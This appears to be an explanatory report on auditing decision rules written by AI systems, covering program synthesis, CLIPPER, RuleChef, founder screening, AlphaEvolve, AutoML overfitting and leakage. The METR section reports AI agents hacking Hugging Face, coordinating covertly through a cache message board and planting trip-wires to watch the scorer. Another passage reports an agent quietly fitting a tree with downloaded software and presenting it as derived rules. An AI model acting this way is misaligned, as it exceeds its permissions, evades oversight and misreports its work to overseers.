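# Auditing decision rules written by AI systems

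## What an AI-written decision rule is and what checking it involves

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision, a score or a flag. Banks use them to screen loan applications, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and public agencies to choose which files a caseworker should open. People have long written such rules by hand or fitted them to past records with statistics, and AI systems now write them too. A large language model (a neural network trained on text, which can also produce program code) can draft a working rule from a description or a table of past cases, and other software can search for a rule automatically.

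### Judging each case, or writing the rule once

An organisation can use a language model on its cases in two ways. It can ask the model for a verdict on every case, or it can ask the model for a rule and then run that rule on every case without the model. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, describe this as the difference between a rule evaluator and a rule generator. Their task was screening start-up founders for investors. For example, asking a model whether each of 4,500 founders has grown an earlier company past 200 employees takes 4,500 calls, and the answer for the same founder can change from one run to the next. Because the founders' profiles were structured records, a line of code could answer the same question without a model.

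This report covers only the second use, in which the AI writes the rule once. The difference matters to anyone who has to check the result. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Safeguards can make per-case judging more orderly. The method in *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) takes a model's answer, gets one or two more by a different route, and uses a fixed function to allow automatic action only when the answers agree. Across 6,000 questions, the strict version automated 70% of items and still acted on 16% of the errors. An auditor can replay each of those decisions from its record, but Chejarla could not reproduce the model's answers on a hosted service. If the rule is fixed, an auditor can also find out how it would decide a case nobody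 has submitted yet.

Some systems run fixed code but still call a model for part of the work. Trooskens and colleagues use "compiled AI" for workflows in which a model writes the code once, the code must pass a set of checks, and the model then no longer controls the workflow. On 400 function-calling tasks, where the program must pick the right software function and fill in its inputs, this approach completed 96% with no model calls at run time. Fixed code alone was not enough for 5,680 scanned invoices with poor text recognition and hundreds of layouts, so the code called a model to extract the fields. In such a hybrid, the thresholds are exact, but a checker has to examine separately how the model reads the numbers they are applied to.

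### A benefits rule in three forms

Take an invented benefits office that wants to pick applications for manual review. Its rule is to flag an application if declared income is under 12,000 and the applicant has spent under 6 months at the address, or if the applicant missed two or more reporting deadlines. As a program, the rule is a few lines long:

```
def flag(case):
    return ((case["income"] < 12000 and case["months_at_address"] < 6)
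            or case["missed_deadlines"] >= 2)
```

Computer scientists use the term "program synthesis" for writing such code automatically from examples, a description or a formal statement of requirements.

The office could also have a scoring rule, a short list of conditions worth points, with a total above which it treats the case as high risk. Here it flags any application with 2 points or more:

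| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Declared income under 12,000 | 1 |
| Under 6 months at the address | 1 |
| Two or more missed reporting deadlines | 2 |

This table and the program agree on every possible application, but a small change to the table can make them disagree. If the table gave one point for each missed deadline, which looks like a harmless simplification, an applicant with a low income and one missed deadline would reach 2 points, although the program would let that application through.

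AutoML, or automated machine learning, is software that chooses, tunes and combines prediction models without a human modeller. Given past applications and their outcomes, it might return the average of 300 decision trees. The office enters an application, gets a number such as 0.34, and flags the application if the number is above 0.30. The model is as fixed as the program, but instead of the figure 12,000 it may contain hundreds of different income thresholds, each of which shifts the result slightly, and nobody can work out the rule by reading them in one sitting.

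In all three forms, the generator is the AI system or search procedure that writes the decision rule, and the artifact is the finished rule, which runs without the generator. The usual comparison is with learned weights, the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine its behaviour but do not state a rule in words or code. An office that had a language model judge every application would be relying directly on learned weights. The two can overlap, since an AutoML system can put a small neural network into its artifact.

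What a checker can do also depends on access. A checker with white-box access can inspect the code or weights, while one with black-box access can only submit cases and see the outputs. Someone with black-box access to the AutoML model might fit a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates its outputs, and study that instead. The risk is that the surrogate's outputs differ from the AutoML model's for the applicants who matter most.

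### Verification, validation and audit

A specification is a precise statement of what a rule must or must never do. The office's sentence about income, address and deadlines is almost a specification, but it leaves out what should happen when the address date is blank. If the database stores a blank as zero months, the program will flag every low-income applicant whose date is missing. Nobody at the office has decided how to treat these applicants, so it is unclear whether flagging them is a bug.

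Verification means showing that an artifact meets its specification, and validation means showing that it does its job in the world. The software engineer Barry Boehm separated the two in 1984 with two questions that textbooks still repeat. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

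Verifying the benefits rule means checking whether the code does what the office asked. A checker can try an income of exactly 12,000, a move five and then six months ago, and one and then two missed deadlines. Misplaced brackets are a typical fault. For example, if the code requires a low income together with either a recent move or missed deadlines, a well-paid applicant with four missed deadlines wrongly escapes review. The checker can find this mistake with a single test case, without knowing whether anyone's application was actually wrong.

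Validation does require it, because the question is now whether the flag finds real errors. Mahesh and colleagues score their founder rules by "precision lift", which carries over directly:

lift = P(error | flagged) / P(error)

If 5% of all applications contain an error and 15% of flagged ones do, the lift is 3. They keep a rule if its lift is above 1, a one-sided significance test gives p < 0.05, and it matches between 1% and 50% of cases. This filter is deliberately permissive because a later statistical step decides how much each surviving rule counts. Used alone, it would be too weak for the benefits office, since a 5% test would let through one or two of 30 worthless candidate rules by luck. The office also learns about errors only in the files it opens. To calculate lift, it needs the error rate among all applications, which it cannot estimate unless it reviews a random sample of unflagged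 ones too.

People who favour generated code sometimes treat verification and validation as the same thing. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) claims that once an analyst has validated the code, "any error is a programming error that can be found and fixed." This is true of errors such as misplaced brackets. But if people who have just moved make no more mistakes on their forms than anyone else, the address condition will send the wrong people to review even though the code runs correctly, and debugging will not fix that.

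The checks in *Compiled AI* show how easily the two can be confused in practice. Each piece of generated code goes through a security scan, a syntax check, trial runs on test inputs, and a comparison of its outputs with reference answers. That comparison is a form of validation if the reference answers record which applications turned out to contain errors. But if they record which ones caseworkers used to flag, a high score shows only that the rule imitates caseworkers.

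In an audit, someone accountable for the finding examines a rule, its origin and its effects. For the benefits rule, the central question is who is responsible for the flag's effects on people. An auditor would want to know who chose 12,000 and why, and which applicants wait longer for their money. Time at an address is a permitted input, but it may be a proxy, meaning it carries information about a forbidden input. Recent immigrants, for example, have necessarily moved recently. The rule could match its specification exactly, find more errors than chance would, and still fail an audit because of this proxy.

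A person must be answerable for an AI-written decision rule, because the AI system cannot be. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats whoever directs an AI agent as the author of everything the agent writes. The project worked under NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. That requirement cannot be applied if nobody counts as the originator. Whether the law treats the finished rule as AI is a separate question.

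### The artifact and the process that produced it

A checker can look at the finished rule or at the process that produced it: the instructions, the data, the discarded drafts, the test results and the repairs. Some faults are visible in only one of the two.

A process record can look complete even when the rule it describes is wrong. Suppose the specification requires a flag at two or more missed deadlines, the generator's plan repeats this, and every test passed, but the code contains `> 2` and no test used an applicant with exactly two. The error is then visible only in the code. *AuditCoder* (2026) describes a system that produces a program together with a record linking each planned part to its code, checks and repair history. Across 200 programming tasks, an average of 97.25% of the final records had their code, requirements, origin and check fields filled in. Such records are useful,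 but a filled-in check field doesn't show that the check was the right one.

The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose the generator tried 400 combinations of income and address thresholds and kept the one that did best on the same applications the office later used to report the rule's accuracy. The reported accuracy is then too high, but the artifact looks exactly as it would if an experienced official had chosen the thresholds of 12,000 and 6.

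In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this kind of selection in two AI systems that run experiments and write research papers without human help. Both favoured experiments with strong results on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak. The researchers then had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, about chance on an evenly split set, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. This result probably applies only partly to decision rules. A research paper can leave out its code, but a checker with white-box access to a decision rule already has the code, so some of the improvement would not carry over. The logs did help on their own, though, particularly with selective reporting.

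A reader can understand a rule without knowing how the AI system produced it. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that was meant to work out rules from examples. It instead fitted a decision tree with standard software and copied out the branches as if/then rules, which the researchers learned only from logs.

Process records also have weaknesses. In the nuclear-standard project, AI-written summaries of the session logs shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions, so an auditor who receives only the summaries is missing part of the process. A label saying only that a machine wrote the code is less useful than a log but still worth having. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study of 28 developers who could not reliably recognise machine-written code unaided. Once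 told where the code came from, they searched and verified more, and they repaired it better. The label is evidence of the code's origin but doesn't show whether the code is correct.

### A real case: METR's message patterns

A recent investigation used AI both to write fixed rules and to judge items directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated by turning a software cache into a message board. Outside researchers led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to make sense of about 1.2 million entries from that board. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

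The researchers worked with AI agents to write regular expressions that sorted the entries by type. A regular expression is a pattern that a computer matches against text. An entry counted as coordination if it began with "zzHOLD" followed by an underscore, a digit or nothing, and as a question or request if it began with "zzASK". The patterns matched 3,854 coordination messages and 19,327 questions or requests. METR left 81,751 entries uncategorised because looser patterns might have produced more false matches.

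METR's AI agents could have read the messages and classified them directly instead of using patterns. Kumar and colleagues attribute the choice of patterns to bias, citing METR's warning that its agents may have painted "an overly charitable picture" of the behaviour under investigation. This explanation is plausible, but METR's warning was about the summaries and anecdotes its agents produced, and METR did not give it as a reason for using patterns. METR also had a model classify messages directly by project, a task that depended heavily on context. That classifier was so unreliable at separating two of the categories that METR merged them. A charitable agent could still write its leniency into a fixed pattern, but someone can inspect the pattern, and it applies to every message in the same way.

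METR reported limits to its checking. AI agents had filled in the details of most patterns, so the researchers were "not fully confident" that the code matched their design, which is a gap in verification. They also had no time to inspect every pattern for the message types, so they sampled entries that each category had caught or missed. Another set of patterns looked for messages from "trip-wires", which agents had planted to learn when the automatic scorer read their answers. It matched 351 entries, but METR expects most of them to be false positives, because an agent could set off its own trip-wire by accident. Better code would not fix that, because the text of the message doesn't show whether the scorer or the agent set off the trip-wire.

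## Programs written by language models

Before language models, program synthesis usually meant that a designer defined a small formal language with a few permitted building blocks, and software searched for a combination that fitted the examples. For the benefits office, the language might allow only comparisons of a field with a number, joined by "and". Ten fields with 20 possible thresholds each give 200 comparisons, and over 1.3 million ways of combining three of them. A computer can test them all, but longer rules soon require shortcuts. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes earlier work on regular expressions that used evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best patterns so far, and neural networks that turn a description into a pattern. A small language also makes the resulting program easier to check, because it can contain only the permitted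 building blocks.

A language model writes decision rules as ordinary Python code, which can use anything the language offers, including arithmetic and text patterns. The model can also draw on the meaning of field names, so it can guess from a column called `missed_deadlines` that higher values are worse before processing any cases. However, its first program may not run, or may fit only the examples in the prompt. Developers therefore often use a harness, a fixed program that prompts the model for code, runs that code on data and selects which programs to keep.

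### How CLIPPER builds a set of rules

Kumar and colleagues compared search with a language model as ways to generate rules. SLIPPER, a program from 1999, learns rules one at a time and finds each by search. Their system, CLIPPER, replaces the search with a language model and keeps the rest of SLIPPER. Both use boosting, in which each new rule focuses on the cases that earlier rules got wrong.

Every training example carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At the start, the harness balances them so that the positives (the cases the rules should catch) weigh about as much in total as the negatives. One round then has four steps:

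1. The harness draws up to 100 examples, favouring the heavier ones, and puts them in the prompt as a table with their correct labels.
2. The model writes one Python function that should return True for a cluster of positives. The prompt asks for a single list of conditions joined by "and".
3. The harness runs this function on all the training data, including the examples the model never saw. It adds up the weight of the positives that the rule matches (p) and of the negatives that it matches (q), and uses them to give the rule a weight of its own.
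4. The harness reweights the examples, so that the next sample contains more of the cases that the rules still get wrong.

The formula for the rule's weight is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The small term ε keeps the weight finite when a rule matches no negatives at all. If a rule matches positives weighing 0.30 and negatives weighing 0.10, its weight is about ½ ln 3, or 0.55.

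The harness multiplies the weight of each matched positive by e^(−α), here 0.58, and the weight of each matched negative by e^α, here 1.73. This lowers the total weight of the matched positives from 0.30 to 0.17 and raises that of the matched negatives from 0.10 to 0.17. The harness then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Because the two totals are now equal, the same rule would gain nothing in the next round, and the model has to find a different rule.

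The harness can also reject a rule. It compares √p − √q with the possible gain from adjusting the default score, a constant that normally favors "negative". In one run on census data, the model was predicting incomes above $50,000 and proposed a rule for married managers who work at least 40 hours a week. The harness rejected the rule even though it matched more positive weight (p = 0.055) than negative weight (q = 0.022).

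To classify a new case, the finished program adds the weights of all matching rules to the default score and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose the default is −0.80 and two rules weigh 0.55 and 0.40. If no other rules match, a case must match both rules to get a positive prediction, with a total of 0.15. Judging each rule separately is therefore not enough to check the program's decisions.

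### An age limit that rests on two people

In some versions of CLIPPER, the model can also query the harness for how much weight a draft rule would match. Kumar and colleagues print the queries from the first round of a census run with 250 training examples. The model tried a rule for married people with at least a bachelor's degree who work 40 hours a week or more. It later added a minimum age of 30, and the harness accepted the revised rule.

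The head counts can be calculated from the printed weights. The rule matched 17 high earners with or without the age limit. Adding the limit reduced the number of other people matched from eight to six, so the evidence for it comes from two people. The model's comment above the code mentions education, marriage and working hours, but not age.

A reader can see that this rule uses age and marital status, which would be much harder to establish from learned weights. But the code doesn't show whether the number 30 is based on two people or two thousand, so an auditor who wants to challenge it needs the log or the training data.

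### What the language model contributes

The main tests used public tables on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, with a quarter of each table held back for testing. With 1,200 training examples, and with both programs limited to samples of 100 when looking for a rule, CLIPPER got an average of 22.5% of test cases wrong across seven of these tables, and SLIPPER got 23.4% wrong. CLIPPER had the lower average error rate at all nine training sizes.

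SLIPPER doesn't normally have that limit, and when it could search all 1,200 examples, its error fell to 22.0%. CLIPPER reached 21.7% when the harness added "hints" to the prompt, which were the best single conditions for each field found by SLIPPER's search. At 2,000 examples, full SLIPPER was slightly ahead, with 21.3% against CLIPPER's 21.6%. The two are about equally accurate on tables, and the best CLIPPER results come from combining the model with search. In separate development tests, error rose slightly as the sample grew from 100 to 400 examples, and the model made counting errors on long tables.

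The language model has a clear advantage on text. On five spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. SLIPPER can only test whether a word is present. When CLIPPER was limited to the same word lists, its error was still only 16.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing better words rather than from richer code.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge. They tested the idea on eight tables by replacing the names of fields, classes and categories with arbitrary identifiers, leaving the numbers in the tables unchanged. With 250 training examples, average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Error rose by 2.5 points on the reoffending data but fell by 2.2 points on a table about who goes to college.

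A condition can come from what the model has read about the world as well as from the organisation's records. The scoring step gives some protection, since the harness should drop a stereotype that doesn't fit the data. But it will keep one that does fit, even if it fits only because past decisions followed the same stereotype.

The finished rule sets were mostly short. The median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across versions and training sizes, although one run produced 74. Length grows quickly when the task requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Programs that extract values such as sodium level or heart rate from patient notes had a median of about 80 lines of code per kind of value, and there were ten kinds.

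The harness mattered more than the choice of model. Six models run inside CLIPPER had error rates within 1.5 points of one another. With the same counting tool and 1,200 examples, asking for the whole classifier at once gave 24.8% error, compared with 22.4% for the round-by-round method. General-purpose coding agents did well without CLIPPER's harness, but the agent that copied out a fitted decision tree had downloaded standard learning software in 10 of its 24 runs. When the researchers explicitly banned this, its average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

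### Testing revisions on unseen cases

A harness that lets the model revise its rules needs some protection against rules that work only on the examples it was given. Kovács and colleagues measured how much this protection helps. Their system, RuleChef, writes regular expressions, and its main task was to find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They scored the rules with F1, which combines precision (the share of matches that are right) and recall (the share of true items that the rules find) on a scale from 0 to 100.

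A complete rule set written from a single prompt scored 74.2 on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers. When the researchers showed the model its mistakes and let it revise the rules, the score fell to 63.2, because the new patterns fitted little beyond the failures in the prompt. In a third version, which scored 83.5, the harness accepted a revision only if F1 held steady or precision improved on cases the model had not seen. These scores come from single runs, but the 20-point gap between the second and third versions is much larger than the variation of about 3 points between repeat runs. No version scored above 47.8 on names, organisations and places, which follow no fixed format.

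Even so, one bad rule passed the test on unseen cases. It was meant to find quantities, and it matched only two items in those cases, both correctly. Elsewhere it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions. RuleChef discounts small counts with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a rule's true precision. At the usual 95% level, a rule that is right two times out of two gets 34%, and one that is right 95 times out of 100 gets 89%. But RuleChef uses the estimate to settle conflicts between rules rather than to remove them, so the quantity rule stayed in the set.

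The researchers found the fault by reading the rules. They added one sentence of feedback telling the model never to match that format, and F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The repair, which also covered two other rules, took 92 seconds. Learned weights would probably be hard to fix so directly. The score for demographic details fell by 2.7 points in the same round, although nobody had asked for a change there. That may be chance, but it is a reason to retest the whole set after any repair.

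Kumar and colleagues also compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on sorting bank customers' questions into five types. With 200 training examples and the same language model, CLIPPER got 8.0% wrong and RuleChef 39.7%. The comparison puts RuleChef at somewhat of a disadvantage because it gives no answer when no rule matches. That happened on about half of the questions, and the researchers filled in the most common type. In Kovács and colleagues' own test, with a different model, the rules answered 62.5% of the questions and were right on 97.6% of those. An office might prefer such a system if it can pass the remaining cases to a person, but not if it needs an answer every time.

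### Screening start-up founders

Mahesh and colleagues used a similar harness for their founder rules. Their data came from a collection of 9,000 anonymised profiles, 4,500 of them public, that Chen, Ternasky and colleagues describe in *VCBench* (2025). About 9% of the founders count as successful, meaning their company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount.

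The prompt listed 120 founders, half of them successful, along with a description of the fields, eight example rules and an instruction to write 30 new rules. The harness ran each rule on all 4,500 founders and applied the three filters for lift, significance and coverage. In the first round, 19 of the 30 rules were statistically significant. The harness then grouped founders by the rules they matched and looked for groups in which the rules failed to separate successes from failures. It sent statistics and examples from those groups to the model with a request for 30 more rules, of which 21 were significant. Finally, a logistic regression gave each surviving rule a coefficient.

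The researchers set the cut-off to maximise F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall, because a bad investment costs more than a missed one:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

They compared the result with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judging each founder directly.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
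| Rules after the first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules after the second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |

Mahesh and colleagues write that their final rules outperform GPT-4o, which is true of precision but not of F0.5, the measure they tuned for. The final rules' F0.5 is slightly lower than GPT-4o's and clearly lower than it was after the first round. Both methods find about 66 of the 405 successful founders, but the rules flag 176 people and GPT-4o flags 220.

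The last row lists an F0.5 of 25.0%, but its precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3% give 29.8% by the formula. Averaging over separate test groups could explain some difference, but the researchers don't report the groups separately. If 29.8% is correct, the second round improved both measures.

An investor should expect much lower precision in practice. Chen and colleagues put the real success rate at 1.9%, compared with 9% in their data, and warn that scores from the data should not be carried over. If the rules still identified the same share of successes and wrongly flagged the same share of failures, precision would be about 11%.

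### What the rule does with a blank

One of the printed rules looks for founders who attended a top-50 university and have already sold a company or taken one public. With its longer lookups shortened, it reads:

```
any(parse_qs(e.get("qs_ranking", "")) <= 50 for e in educations)
and number_of_prior_exits > 0
```

The QS ranking is a published league table of universities, and `parse_qs` is a helper function that turns its entries into numbers. A reader can understand this rule in a few seconds, and might already ask whether a top-50 university is a proxy for family background. But if a founder's record has no ranking, the code passes an empty piece of text to `parse_qs`, and what happens then depends on the helper. Take a founder who has a prior exit and whose only degree has no ranking:

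| `parse_qs` returns | Result |
|---|---|
| A very large number | No match |
| "Not a number", a special value | No match, because the comparison is always false |
| 0 | A match, as if the university were in the top 50 |
| None, Python's empty value | The program stops with an error |

Mahesh and colleagues specify that the helper returns a decimal number, which should exclude None, but they do not say which of the other three possibilities applies. A checker can find out by running the helper function once on a blank, but not from the printed rule alone, even though that rule is readable and complete in the ordinary sense.

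CLIPPER prompts the model to handle missing values in the rule itself. Its census rule compares the education field with a threshold only if the field has a value. A reader can see from that line that a blank means no match.

The second half of the founder rule counts an empty list of acquisitions as zero exits, a problem that inspecting the code would not solve. According to Chen and colleagues, an empty field can mean that the founder had no exit or that the information is missing. They filled some gaps by checking one data source against another, but only where the match was clear. They warn that founders outside technology, self-funded companies and underrepresented groups are more likely to be absent from the sources or inconsistently recorded. If blanks are more common among those founders, treating a blank as "no" will count against them more often.

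### Rules chosen on the founders who tested them

The reported scores have a separate weakness that reading the rules would not reveal. Mahesh and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the founders into five parts, trained the regression on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test part. This is a fair test only if the test part had no influence on the model. But the harness had already used the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those in the test part, to decide which rules to keep and to produce feedback for the second round.

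The effect is probably largest for narrow rules. The rule with the highest lift in the second round, 6.54, selects founders with technical security experience in the security industry. It matches 17 founders (0.38%), of whom 10 succeeded. Chance alone would give one or two successes, so the rule may well have some predictive value. But it ranked first among 30 candidates on the same data used to calculate its lift, so its lift would probably be lower on a fresh set of founders. This kind of selection effect grows with the number of candidates.

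Four of the five second-round rules with the highest lift, including this one, also match fewer than 1% of founders, so the coverage filter should have removed them. The researchers may have made the list before filtering, but they do not say whether the final model uses these rules.

The 37.5% figure is therefore an optimistic estimate, though the inflation could be small and doesn't show that the rules are bad. The researchers could easily fix this by having the harness choose the rules afresh within each set of four training parts, or by testing the rules on the 4,500 founders whom Chen and colleagues keep private for scoring. CLIPPER's published scores avoid the problem because its developers didn't use the test cases to choose rules and settled the prompts using ten other datasets.

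### Generated rules in Google's data centres

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind coding agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the better versions go into later prompts. The agent produced a short rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. Google has used the rule in its data centres since at least spring 2024, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

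According to Google DeepMind, engineers can interpret this rule, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily because it is readable code. A learned model can also be easy to deploy. *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, from Google Research, describes one built directly into the same scheduler, because a model on separate servers would have depended on the system it was helping to run. Engineers could then test and release the model like any other code change. Readable code still has an advantage after a failure, since an engineer can trace a badly placed job to a line of the rule.

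AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of a chip design. The AlphaEvolve white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the new circuit as functionally equivalent to the old one, which engineers could verify by using the old circuit as a specification. The scheduling rule has no such reference, only a score, and a higher score doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in conditions that the tests left out.

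More recently, AlphaEvolve has written rules for deciding what a computer's cache should discard. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that two days of AlphaEvolve's work replaced months of human effort. Other companies now use the system too, including the chemical company BASF. Google Cloud quotes BASF as saying that, after several failed attempts to model its supply network, it now has a model that copies its staff's decisions. A high score for that model shows only that it imitates the staff well, as with a benefits rule scored against caseworkers' past flags.

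## Models assembled by AutoML

AutoML software builds models using existing learning algorithms, which are procedures that turn past cases into a prediction model. A language model, by contrast, has to write a program's conditions itself. There are dozens of learning algorithms, and each has settings that somebody must fix before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. AutoML software tries many combinations of algorithm and settings, then keeps the one with the lowest error on cases held back from training.

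Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, stated this as one problem and found no sign that anyone had done so before:

(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜, λ ∈ Λ(A) of (1/k) Σᵢ L(A, λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

Here 𝒜 is the set of available algorithms, Λ(A) is the set of settings that algorithm A allows, and L is the error rate. The software measures this error by cross-validation, as Mahesh and colleagues did with five parts of their founder data. It divides the data into k parts and leaves out one part each time it trains, using that part as the validation data. It then selects the combination of algorithm and settings with the lowest average error. The formula has no term for whether a model is readable or uses its inputs sensibly.

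The software chose among 39 methods from WEKA, an open-source collection. It could not try every combination, so it fitted a rough model that predicted a combination's error from the results so far. It used those predictions to pick the next combination, trained it, and updated the rough model, repeating these steps until time ran out. One version picked every second combination at random in case the rough model was misleading.

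Thornton and colleagues wanted to help non-experts, who often chose algorithms by reputation or left the settings at their defaults. The person who receives an AutoML model may therefore have little idea what a reasonable one looks like.

### Agents that run the whole process

Auto-WEKA could choose only from a list its designers had drawn up. A language-model agent writes the training program itself, including the data-cleaning steps. It then runs the program, reads the score or the error message, and revises the code.

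The usual test of such agents is MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Each agent gets 24 hours per contest and earns a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). An early reference agent won medals in 16.9% of contests, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.2% for its agent, but on a subset of 30 contests and with eight graphics processors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

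AIRA2 keeps a population of candidate programs, ranked by score. Whenever one of its eight workers is free, the system picks a parent program and has an agent change it, or occasionally combine it with a second parent. The chance of picking the program ranked r out of N is proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. With ten programs, the best one becomes the parent 45% of the time and the worst almost never.

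*FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 research tasks. One agent that just kept improving its best version so far nearly matched the best agent that explored a branching tree of alternatives. This simpler search should be easier to audit, because each version it keeps is an edit of the one before.

### What the auditor receives

The model that AutoML software selects is often an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. The software can average the outputs or use stacking, in which another model learns how to combine them. Ensembles tend to be accurate because their models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. On one forecasting task, AIRA2 combined eight neural networks of two different designs to beat the best published result.

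The benefits office might receive a step that fills in blanks, a step that rescales the numbers, two prediction models and a stacking formula. Anyone can look up how each part works, but nobody has written down how they behave together. Suppose that both models give a lower risk as income rises, and that the stacking step has learned the formula

final score = 1.3 × (model A) − 0.4 × (model B)

A negative weight like this can arise when two models give similar answers. Now take an applicant whose income rises by 1,000:

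| | Model A | Model B | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.294 |
| After the rise | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.321 |

The office flags scores above 0.30, so it now flags the applicant for earning more, even though both models' risk estimates fell. A plain average of those estimates could not do this. An auditor who reads each model's documentation will miss the problem, but can find it by checking the signs of the stacking weights or by querying the whole artifact with pairs of applicants.

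The step that fills in missing values can matter just as much. If it replaces a missing address date with the median time at an address, say 31 months, applicants without a date count as settled, whereas the short program could treat them as having just moved.

The office could avoid most of this by restricting the search. The formula stays the same, but 𝒜 contains only methods whose results a person can read. Auto-WEKA's list already included several, such as logistic regression, a rule based on a single field, and a tree with one question. The office could allow trees with up to four questions and let the software choose the questions and thresholds.

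A restricted search may produce a less accurate model. To measure the difference, the office can run both searches and score the best model from each on the same new cases. If the ensemble is right on ten more applications out of 1,000, the difference could easily be luck, and the small tree would be much easier to explain to an applicant.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the software trains 100 candidates, each of which would be right on 80% of applications in the long run, and compares them on the same 1,000 past applications. The measured accuracy of each candidate varies around 80% with a standard error of

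√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.26 percentage points. Some candidates do better than they deserve on these particular applications, and the software keeps the one that does best. If their errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to be right about 83.2% of the time, which is 3.2 points too high.

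The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 4.9 points for 10,000 candidates. More validation data reduces it. For 100 candidates, it would be 1.0 point with 10,000 applications instead of 1,000. Real candidates also tend to fail on the same difficult applications, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the excess too. With a correlation of 0.75 and 1,000 applications, the excess for 100 candidates falls by half, to 1.6 points.

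A fresh test set fixes the problem because the winner's luck came from the 1,000 applications used to choose it. On 1,000 new applications, the winner will score 80% on average, with a standard error of 1.26 points. The office must use this set only for the final measurement. If it tests ten finalists on the new applications and keeps the best, that model's score will again tend to be too high.

As with the founder rules, an auditor needs to know how many candidates there were. Reading the selected model does not show this, because even a four-question tree looks the same whether it was the only candidate or the best of 100.

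An inflated score does not always mean that the software chose badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked at the choice itself, using seven published collections of tuning runs. For each run, they took the succession of candidates that had led on validation error and asked whether an earlier leader had a lower test error than the final one:

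overtuning = test error of the final leader − lowest test error of any leader so far

They divided this by the largest improvement over the first candidate that any leader achieved. A value of 0 means the search lost nothing, and a value above 1 means it ended with a worse model than it started with. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and about 10% were above 1. These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test result much. Overtuning varied widely across the collections, from almost none in one to severe cases in more than 15% of runs in two others.

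Small datasets carry the most risk. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier tests of Auto-sklearn, another AutoML system, in which gaps between validation and test scores were common on datasets of 1,000 cases or fewer. An office that has reviewed only a few hundred files should expect the same gaps.

Agents add another difficulty because they often choose their own validation data. In *MARS* (2026), the stated goal is the best score on hidden test data, but the agent can only maximise a validation score. If nobody supplies a validation set, the agent has to make one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the effect of having the system split the data instead. Every candidate used the same split, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agents could not see the answers in the last two parts, and the system calculated the scores.

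With this arrangement, the agent's average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agent made its own splits and reported its own scores, its average position stayed at about the 57th percentile despite the two extra days of search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noisy measurement rather than overfitting to the data, because choosing the final model on the search cases worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched ones. Part of the noise came from lucky splits, and part came from bugs in the agents' scoring code, some of which produced perfect scores regardless of the data. For an auditor, a lucky split is still a selection effect, because if each candidate has its own validation cases, a mediocre candidate can also win by getting an easy set.

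### Leakage

A score on a fresh test set is reliable only if training used nothing from that set and no input that gives away the outcome. Data scientists call either fault leakage. Suppose the office's records have a column called `repayment_plan`, which caseworkers fill in only after they have found an error. A model trained on closed files will learn that any entry in this column means an error. It will score very well on other closed files, including a fresh set, but fail on new applications, where the column is always blank. Test cases must therefore contain only the information that was available on the day of the decision.

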